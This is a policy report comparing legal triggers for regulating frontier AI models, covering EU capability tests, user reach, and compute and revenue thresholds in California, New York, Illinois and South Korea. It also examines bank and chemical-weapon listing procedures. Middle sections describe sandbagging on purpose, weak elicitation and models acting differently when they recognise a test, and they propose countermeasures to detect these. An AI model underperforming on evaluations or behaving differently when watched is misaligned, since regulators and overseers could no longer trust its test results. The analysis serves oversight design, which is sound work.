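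Every model would first undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored low and showed no warning signs would usually need no further tests. All other models, and any model meant for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis, would go on to detailed safety tests.

Vanschoren doesn't specify how the capability and safety results should combine. If a model had to be both highly capable and prone to harm, the trigger would exempt a very capable model that behaved well in tests. If either were enough, the trigger would also cover weaker models with dangerous tendencies. His main argument, that a model can be risky without being at the frontier, favours the second option. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the Commission would have trouble designating a model on safety results alone.

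The tests also vary in quality. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control early-stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many such tests cover very narrow topics. Many also use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

Some safety benchmarks are poorly suited to triggering a legal duty because they test a model's safeguards. For classification, it's more useful to know what the model can do without them. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, measures how well a model resists requests for dangerous or illegal help, and many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time. A low failure rate shows that the safeguards work, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove them with further training.

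### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines harms that depend on how many people use a model. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one side of a political question has little effect on any one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it. The model doesn't need to be at the frontier to do this. The paper describes these harms as less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but almost certainly happening already.

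The paper defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Someone who reads an AI-written article doesn't count, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model. Each company that offers access to a model, including those that host other developers' models, would report its monthly users, leaving out people who had tried it only once or so. Suppose that 3 million people in the EU use an open model through its developer's app, 1.5 million through one hosting company and 500,000 through another. The AI Office would add these up to get 5 million, even though the developer could see only 3 million. Some people would be counted twice, but the paper predicts that the effect would be small.

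The paper rejects the easier alternatives. Downloads and social media mentions show that a model is popular, but not how many people in the EU use it in a given month. Surveys don't work because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it. Relying on company reports might require hundreds of companies to file them, and the paper leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand this. The reports would also leave out people who run a model on their own computers.

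Röttger and colleagues suggest treating reach as relevant only when a model has millions of users. Annex XIII presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Business registrations don't measure how many people use a model, because a registered business may never use it or may run an app with a million customers. Monthly user counts would help the Commission tell these cases apart.

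Even with good data, reach alone would be a weak reason to designate a model, because the duties for systemic-risk models mostly concern dangerous capabilities. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce political bias, although a provider could include tests for bias in its risk assessment.

### Deliberately low scores

Providers now have an incentive to report high benchmark scores. If a high score brought legal duties, some would prefer a low one and could train their models to do badly on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest three defences. The regulator would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch violations. It could also use hidden questions. Finally, a low score would hurt the provider commercially, because customers would take it as a sign of a poor model.

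Commercial pressure deters a provider from understating its model's capability only if customers and officials see the same score. Otherwise, the provider could send the regulator a poor result while advertising a good one, so officials should at least compare the two.

The screening steps make cheating easier. A provider could end the testing of DeepSeek-V3 early by lowering its MMLU-Pro result by a little more than 11 points, to below 65 per cent. The same change would reduce the combined score only from 1.83 to about 1.53, still far above the cut-off. The regulator could close this loophole by running the later tests itself on a random sample of the models whose testing ends early.

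### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full capability in testing. A provider can get a low score without changing its model by testing it badly, and the effect can be large. V4-Pro scored 72.9 per cent on GPQA-diamond when it answered immediately and 90.1 per cent when it reasoned for as long as it could. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 31.7 and 95.2 per cent.

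Hobbhahn and colleagues would limit this by prescribing how to run each test. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, the model would reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and the provider would average three runs on all of them except MMLU-Pro. But they don't fix how long the model may reason, which matters most for V4-Pro and is what went wrong with DeepSeek-R1 in their own trial. The instructions should set a generous token limit and require the model's highest reasoning setting.

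Agent benchmarks are harder to standardise because the result also depends on the software around the model, so two evaluators can get different scores without either cheating. CAISI and DeepSeek both measured V4-Pro at about 90 per cent on GPQA-diamond. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent benchmark, DeepSeek reported 80.6 per cent but CAISI got 74, according to takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026).

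Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's result prevail if the regulator uses the methods the provider claims to have used and gets a much better result than the provider did. This rule catches a provider that misreports its tests but not one that openly uses weak methods. The regulator's result should also prevail when the regulator uses better methods that an ordinary customer could use.

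### Models that recognise tests

A model might also do worse on a test without its provider intending it. Benchmark questions have a recognisable format, and some models' written reasoning has included remarks that a task looks like a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results could miss an ability or make the model appear safer than it is. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss cheating by providers but not this problem.

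Hidden questions help if the model has memorised the public ones, but it may still recognise that it is being tested. Vanschoren's tests with simulated user conversations are closer to ordinary use. He also wants experts to attack models by hand and regulators to keep monitoring them after release, which could reveal behaviour that a fixed test misses. Officials with access to a model's weights could also train it briefly on correct answers. If its score then jumps, it probably had the ability all along. None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden abilities, so a low score should count for less than a high one.

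### Composite indices

The JRC formula works only for models that took the same four tests. When the regulator replaces a benchmark, it has to recalculate the weights, and old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Item response theory, a method from school and university testing, can solve this. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, so that solving a hard task raises a model's score more than solving an easy one. The regulator can then compare two models even if they took different tests, provided enough other models link the tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a similar approach to put models from different years on one scale, which would make it easier to track the frontier as it advances.

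CAISI used item response theory to rate V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. V4-Pro scored about 800, with a margin of error of 28, according to takoekino.pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. On the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, V4-Pro scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Ferra.ru's *DeepSeek V4 уступила лидерам ИИ по результатам тестов* (2026).

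Both indices put V4-Pro behind the leading American models, but they differ on the trend. The Decoder reports that CAISI found a growing gap between American and Chinese models, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. In October 2026, after further Chinese releases, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3 per cent, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). A legal cut-off based on any of these indices would depend heavily on which tests the index's publisher chose.

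### Government tests

The choice of tests explains much of CAISI's result. On the public GPQA-diamond benchmark, V4-Pro was one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. On a private cybersecurity benchmark it scored about 32 per cent, against 71 for GPT-5.5. Two of the nine benchmarks were private, and the gaps were widest on those two. The reason could be that DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public tests or that the model is weaker at hacking, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

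Private tests are harder to cheat on, but outsiders can't repeat them. The Decoder also suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. The Commission would face a similar objection if it designated a model using secret questions, because the provider has a right to see the evidence against it. The Commission could show the provider the questions and then retire them, or let an independent expert check the results in confidence.

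The main advantage of using a government test as a trigger is that it can measure a dangerous ability directly, whereas a composite score shows only how a model compares with others. A dangerous model doesn't become safer when better models appear, so tests for specific dangers would be a better basis for deciding when the strict rules can stop applying to a model.

Government institutes can't test every model, but private evaluators could take on some of the work. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers a later version of V4-Pro. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto the findings. These terms remove the most obvious pressures on an evaluator, but the provider still decides whether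 to commission a test and whom to hire. For classification, the AI Office would therefore need to choose the evaluator itself.

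## Adding a revenue test to the compute figure

Three US states have avoided the problem of measuring capability by pairing the compute threshold with a revenue threshold. California did this first, in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two thresholds. To apply them, an official needs to know only how much compute a developer used and how much revenue it had the year before.

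### California's two tiers

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", and is also a "large frontier developer" if they and their affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the compute threshold is the same as in President Biden's revoked executive order and higher than the EU's.

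The compute total includes the original training run, any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), and other material modifications. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer might report a lower total in California than in the EU for the same model. The law doesn't cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

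The law targets "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

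| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, review it yearly and justify material changes within 30 days |
| New models | Publish basic facts on release, such as intended uses and supported languages | Summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
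| Internal use | No regular reports | Send the state a summary of any risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No extra duty |
| Safety staff | Don't punish them for reporting serious dangers or violations | Run an anonymous reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

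The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about that risk. California therefore still requires capability testing, but only from developers the law already covers, and it lets each company choose its own tests. This is close to the order Heim and Koessler recommend, with an easy-to-apply filter first and capability results later. Under this approach, a company could set its capability thresholds too high and still comply, as long as it published them and followed its plan.

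Revenue also determines whether California can impose a civil penalty. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that conceals an incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under it, though its employees can still sue over retaliation. New York and Illinois limit their main penalties in the same way.

### Where the $500 million came from

An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The same round of amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $500 million figure is therefore best understood as a political compromise about which companies to burden rather than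 an estimate of where danger begins.

The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also wrote that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 doesn't address that concern, since it keeps the 10^26 threshold and exempts some developers above it from the heavier duties. But its crude trigger is easier to defend because the duties it imposes are mostly paperwork, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk.

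### How California reviews its definitions

The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere, consult industry, academics and the open-source community, and align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers determine whether they are covered before they train or deploy a model.

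The Assembly committee says the department may recommend criteria based on capability. In practice, the department's instructions favour keeping compute and revenue. Before training starts, a developer knows its revenue for the previous year but can only forecast the model's benchmark score.

The department can only advise, and changing the definitions requires a new law, so California cannot act quickly on the results of its scheduled reviews. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation. California officials also cannot designate a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP or exempt a harmless one above it. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold by delegated act but has no deadline for doing so.

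### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's almost word for word.

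Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model for the states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
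|---|---|---|---|
| Main start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Disclosure statement naming the owners | Not required | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

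In all three states the revenue test determines which developers bear the most expensive duties, and Illinois has made it matter more by adding an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor with technical expertise, give it access to unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report with redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe.

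New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to share the cost of administering the law. These requirements begin in Illinois on 1 January 2027, a year before its audits do. Both states will publish lists of the companies that file. California has no such register, so its Attorney General has to work out which companies exceed $500 million in revenue. This is easy for listed companies, which publish accounts, but harder for private ones.

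### South Korea's further conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, which took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*), also start from 10^26 FLOP, but their additional conditions concern the technology and its risk, not revenue. Operators of covered systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and protect users (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

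Lawyers' summaries disagree about whether a system must meet every condition or only one. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which discusses the drafts, refers to systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk, so either condition would be enough. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* instead describes the draft decree as covering systems that reach 10^26 FLOP and also meet publicly announced criteria. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* likewise says that a model must meet every criterion, including the use of state-of-the-art technology.

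The reading that requires both conditions is better supported, because Chambers follows the structure of the decree's definition, while ZwillGen describes the law together with its guidelines. ZwillGen gives the compute threshold as operations "per second", which must be a mistake, because the same sentence describes the threshold as cumulative.

A test of this kind can exempt an outdated or harmless model that took a lot of compute to train, but somebody has to judge whether a model is state of the art and how risky it is. If the ministry has to show that a model meets every condition, an uncertain case falls outside the rules, whereas the EU's presumption would cover it.

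The safety duties may not have applied to anyone at first. According to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, the government believed no existing model met the requirements. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the duties a world first. However, the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had begun five months earlier.

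### What revenue measures

The best argument for a revenue test is that it identifies companies that can afford to comply. The Assembly committee gives this reason for California's two tiers, which place the stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers. An annual audit that costs $1 million would take 0.2 per cent of a $500 million company's revenue but 20 per cent of a $5 million company's.

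For now, though, the compute threshold excludes most companies that couldn't afford to comply. A developer that can pay some $70 million in chip rental for a 10^26 run can also afford to write a safety plan. The revenue test will be more useful as compute gets cheaper. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the same run would cost about $7 million after seven years, and the revenue test would then keep small firms out of the upper tier without new legislation.

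Revenue is also a rough sign of how widely people use a company's models, because a company that earns a lot from AI usually has many customers. But SB 53 counts all revenue, including sales of cars or groceries, and revenue doesn't reflect how many people use a model for free. An open model could have 50 million users and earn its developer nothing. If lawmakers care about reach, monthly users would be a better measure, though they are hard to count.

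A company's revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous its model is. The model's capabilities and safeguards determine whether it can evade its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. Higher sales don't change that, although they may increase the number of people who could misuse the model.

The penalties don't reflect ability to pay either. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that has just crossed the threshold and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion. Under the AI Act, the same two companies could face fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, or about $15 million and $600 million.

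### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that frontier AI rules should apply to the large companies that develop the technology, and that the trigger should be a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development. A threshold for individual models would then matter much less.

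Much of the risk comes from how a company operates. It might protect its models badly, ignore warnings from its staff or give an unreleased model too much freedom on the company's computers. These problems can affect several models at once and arise before the company has a finished model to classify. A company-level trigger also avoids arguments about whether a new version counts as a separate model, and it still applies when developers move compute from training to inference.

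California's SB 53 already follows part of this approach. The safety framework, the anonymous reporting channel and the summaries of internal risks all concern the company's conduct. But the trigger is still based on the model, because none of these duties apply until the company trains one above 10^26 FLOP.

The main objection is that a company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do, as DeepSeek shows. Supporters of a spending trigger could reply that building a leading model normally takes a lot of money, so spending should track frontier capabilities more closely than revenue does. This is a fair answer for companies that develop their own technology from scratch, but it works less well for a company that cheaply distils or modifies a rival's model.

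Spending is also easier to dispute than revenue. A company could classify an engineer's salary or the cost of a data centre as product spending instead of AI research, and no law has yet had to settle the boundary between the two.

The argument for company-level duties is stronger than the argument for a company-level trigger. Good security and honest reporting are worth requiring across a company, but an outsider still needs to know which model a test result describes. A law could regulate a company's conduct and still use the capabilities of its models to decide whether the company is covered.

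### A well-funded laboratory with no sales

Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own research. Money from investors isn't revenue under ordinary accounting. Even if the company earned 4 per cent interest on the full amount and the state counted that interest as revenue, its revenue would be only $120 million.

Under California law, this company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The company doesn't need to have a safety framework or send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. It also doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to others.

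If the company starts selling access in January 2027 and earns $2 billion that year, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Until then, it could release several models under the lighter rules. When its status changes, California gives it no transition period to prepare a framework, whereas Illinois allows 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The Department of Technology could recommend adding a condition based on capital raised or annual spending as an alternative to the revenue test. Under the statute, the department must keep the definition of large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies, and a start-up with $3 billion fits that description. The added condition would cover such a start-up without covering firms that have little money.

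### State-backed developers

New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental organisation. A laboratory within a government ministry would therefore seem to fall outside both laws, however capable its models. California's chapter doesn't define the word, so it is less clear whether that law would cover such a laboratory.

A separate company that a government funds could still count as a frontier developer but might have little revenue, because the state could pay its costs through grants or give it computing time. The government's own income probably wouldn't count in New York or Illinois, since an affiliate also has to be a "person". The revenue of other companies the same government controls might count, which could oddly put a small AI developer in the upper tier because the state also owns an oil company.

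Universities raise a similar problem. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic AI research. The Illinois act has no such exemption, and a private university with a large hospital could have more than $500 million in revenue while its AI laboratory has almost no budget of its own. But few universities could afford a 10^26 training run.

### Subsidiaries and partners

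A company can't escape the upper tier just by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. All three laws count the revenue of affiliates, meaning any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that major investors may be included, but that would depend on whether they control the developer, and California's statute doesn't define control.

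Suppose a technology company owns 30 per cent of a laboratory that has $150 million in revenue. The technology company sells access to the laboratory's model and earns billions. Because it doesn't control the laboratory, its revenue doesn't count towards the laboratory's total. It isn't a frontier developer either, because it didn't train the model. As a result, neither company owes the heavier duties for the model, even though a very large business sells access to it.

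New York requires large frontier developers that are private companies to name anyone who owns at least 5 per cent of them, which could help officials investigate such arrangements. But a laboratory that considers itself below the threshold wouldn't file this information.

The California and New York laws may have another gap, because their definitions combine affiliates' revenue but have no rule for combining their compute. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a sister company continues training it with another 6 × 10^25, the model has passed 10^26 but neither company has used that much itself. A California court would probably reject such an obvious workaround, since SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. Illinois's definition is worded slightly differently and arguably covers the second company.

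### Currencies and accounts

The revenue threshold is in US dollars, but the statutes don't specify an exchange rate. A Chinese developer with revenue of 3.55 billion yuan would have about $507 million at 7.0 yuan to the dollar and $493 million at 7.2. It could therefore enter or leave the upper tier without any change in its business. Specifying the average rate over the year would settle which rate applies, although some companies would still be close to the threshold.

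Accounting methods can make a bigger difference. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company, which keeps 30 per cent. The developer might record $600 million as revenue or only the $420 million it receives, depending on the contract and the accounting rules it follows. SB 53 refers to "gross revenues", which suggests the larger number, but doesn't define the term.

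The statutes measure revenue over the calendar year, although Steptoe's summary refers to the fiscal year. A company whose accounts run from April to March would have to recalculate its revenue for January to December. If it is growing fast, the two totals could fall on different sides of $500 million.

The Digital Markets Act handles fluctuations better by looking at turnover in each of the last three financial years. That would work badly for AI, because a new company could become a leading developer in under three years. A better rule would apply the duties after one year above the threshold and lift them only after two or three years below it.

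### Six cases under three rules

The table compares a compute-only threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the EU rule and SB 53's upper tier. The compute-only rule and SB 53 use the same compute threshold, so any difference between their results comes from SB 53's revenue test. "Open to exemption" means that the developer can request an exemption, which may be refused. The EU results assume that the model is on the EU market.

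| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute only | EU rule | SB 53's upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | No published figure | Caught if above 10^26 | Caught if above 10^25, open to exemption | Caught if above 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | About 3.8 × 10^25 | Missed | Caught, open to exemption | Missed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Missed | Missed unless the Commission designates it | Missed |
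| ESM3, the protein-design model | About 10^24 | Missed | Missed unless the Commission designates it, which requires it to be general-purpose | Missed |
| Typical case: a strong model from a laboratory with no sales | 2 × 10^26 (assumed) | Caught | Caught, open to exemption | Missed, but the basic duties apply |
| Typical case: a weak general-purpose model from a large retailer | 2 × 10^26 (assumed) | Caught | Caught, open to exemption | Caught, with no exemption |

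For the three real models with published estimates, revenue makes no difference under SB 53. Meta earns far more than $500 million, but Llama falls short of the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama on the combined capability measure, yet it is even further below the threshold. Llama exceeds the lower EU threshold, and only the EU can designate DeepSeek-V3 or ESM3 individually.

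Adding the revenue test changes the result only for the laboratory with no sales, whose strong model it exempts from the heavier duties. The retailer stays in the upper tier because of its grocery sales, even though its weak model poses little risk. An exemption based on capability would handle both cases correctly if the capability tests were reliable.

Nobody outside the companies can say how many developers are in that laboratory's position. The lists in New York and Illinois will cover only large frontier developers, and none of the three laws requires a public register of the smaller ones.

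## How international bodies add and remove regulated items

The European Commission decides on its own whether to exempt or designate a model, and California's thresholds apply automatically. If many countries wanted to share one trigger under a treaty, they would need a way to decide together. Governments already have joint procedures for banks, chemical weapons, drugs, pollutants and disease outbreaks. These five procedures differ a great deal in how long they take, how much weight expert advice carries, and whether a government can refuse the result.

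### Banks: a score with an override

The list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy, is the closest match to a compute presumption that officials can override. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, designed the score used to identify these banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, published the first list in November 2011 and updates it every November.

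According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the score combines 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other financial institutions, the difficulty of replacing the bank's services, and complexity. For each indicator, officials divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3 per cent of the total scores 300. They combine the indicators within each category and average the five results. A bank with category scores of 120, 210, 110, 90 and 130 would score 132, just above the cut-off of 130.

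The committee fixed that cut-off at the end of 2012. It hasn't become outdated as the AI Act's 10^25 threshold has, because it is based on a bank's share of a total that grows with the industry. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* puts the sample's combined exposures, its measure of size, at €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 and €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024. A bank therefore needed about €860 billion in exposures to score 130 for size in 2013, and about €1.46 trillion in 2024. Erben and colleagues' idea of setting the compute threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would also adjust automatically, but it would depend on a single developer, while the bank score depends on at least 75 banks.

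The Basel Committee also makes the score easy to predict. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 indicators, and the committee publishes the totals, so anyone can work out a bank's score. The indicators have fixed weights, unlike the ten factors that FSOC had to weigh before it designated MetLife.

A bank just above the threshold also faces a lighter burden than an AI developer would. A bank that scores from 130 to 229 must hold extra capital, as a cushion against losses, equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises in steps to 2.5 per cent for scores from 430 to 529. Listed banks must also prepare for an orderly failure and meet stricter risk-management standards. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer has the same duties for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as for one trained with 10^27.

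#### Who can change the result

Supervisors in a bank's home country, or in another country where it operates, can propose adding it to the list if it scores below 130, or moving it to a different capital level if it is already listed. The Basel Committee then makes a recommendation, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decision.

The committee expects such changes to be rare and wants evidence that others can verify. Supervisors may argue only about how much damage the bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. The European Commission similarly refuses to treat safeguards as grounds for exempting an AI model. In both cases, good risk management doesn't change whether the strict rules apply.

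A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, while a foreign supervisor needs more evidence to raise the requirement than to lower it. The committee's reason is that its standards are minimums, which a home country is free to exceed. The rule also makes it harder for a government to protect its own banks or burden a rival's.

The Bank of Italy used the override to keep UniCredit, an Italian bank, on the list. UniCredit's score fell from 145 to 123 on data for the end of 2021, which would otherwise have removed it. According to the ESRB (2022), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, most of the fall came from changes in the scoring method and a weaker euro, which inflated the figures of non-European banks. The Bank of Italy judged that UniCredit was no less important than before and placed it in the class with the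 smallest extra capital requirement. The Financial Stability Board's *2022 list of global systemically important banks* (2022) therefore had the same 30 banks as the year before.

UniCredit left the list a year later, so the override only delayed its exit. The case also shows the weakness of a relative score, which can change because of what happens to other banks. A compute threshold based on a share of the industry's total would have the same weakness, because if one developer misreported its training compute, every other developer's share would shift.

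Officials have also used judgement to settle a political question. Euro-area countries argued that their banks' business between member countries should count as partly domestic, because one system now supervises it. The Basel Committee (2022) agreed to calculate a second score for these banks, which includes 66 per cent of the reduction they would get if that business counted as fully domestic. If full domestic treatment would cut a bank's score from 340 to 310, its second score would be about 320, low enough for a smaller capital requirement. The committee ruled that the second score couldn't take any bank off the list.

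#### From data to duty

The Financial Stability Board's *2023 list of global systemically important banks* (2023) added China's Bank of Communications, using data from the end of 2022. The bank's extra capital requirement of 1 per cent began on 1 January 2025. The listing therefore came about 11 months after the date of the data, and the capital requirement took effect two years after that date.

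Removal takes effect faster than addition, because a lower requirement applies at once unless national authorities delay it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, duties start at once but an exemption takes time.

The same update removed Credit Suisse, eight months after the bank collapsed and its rival UBS agreed to buy it. A yearly list can't reflect changes between updates, though the delay did little harm here because Credit Suisse was under the stricter rules when it failed.

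States don't need a formal way to opt out, because the list isn't legally binding. Under the Financial Stability Board's charter (2012), its main decision-making body acts by consensus, and the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The Basel Committee also decides by consensus. It has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force, but it expects its members to implement its standards fully and on time. Each country then imposes the capital requirement under its own law. The Federal Reserve sets the amount for American banks (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, Reuters).

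The list has become very stable. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) names the same 29 banks as the year before, and Gandel reports that the 2026 list left the membership unchanged. Only two banks moved to a different capital level in 2026, and any increase takes effect on 1 January 2028. Having so few changes to argue about makes it much easier for the FSB to work by consensus.

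### Chemical weapons: silence counts as consent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears in the treaty's three schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals governments have to declare and open to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors therefore have less chance of finding out who makes a chemical that isn't on them.

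Schedule 1 has the strictest controls. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A chemical belongs on the schedule if someone has developed or used it as a weapon, or if it poses a high risk because, for example, its structure and toxicity resemble those of a listed agent. It should also have little or no peaceful use. Like the AI Act's criteria for designation, these guidelines require judgement, but a laboratory can establish exactly which chemical it has.

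Amending the main text of the convention requires a special conference, and a single negative vote there blocks the change. Article XV provides an easier route for the schedules:

1. Any member state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to assess its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal. It needs a two-thirds majority of all its members.
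3. If no member state objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands.
4. If any state objects, the full Conference of member states decides at its next session. It tries to reach consensus and can otherwise decide by two-thirds of those present and voting.
5. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets another date.

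A proposal that nobody opposes can become binding in about a year. If a state objects, the Conference can still outvote it and adopt the proposal. No state can opt out of a change to the schedules without leaving the convention.

States first used this route successfully after the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents not then listed in the schedules. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these chemicals. The Executive Council recommended the addition on 14 January 2019.

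Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was behind the attack, objected. It had also submitted its own proposal covering further chemicals. Negotiations continued until 27 November 2019, when the Conference adopted by consensus both the joint proposal and a revised version of Russia's. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. The process took 13 months from proposal to decision and almost 20 months from proposal to legal effect.

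The possibility of a two-thirds vote probably helped bring about a deal, because Russia couldn't block the joint proposal by itself. But Russia also had something to gain, since the chemicals it had proposed went onto the schedule at the same meeting. A state with nothing to add to the list might have had less reason to settle.

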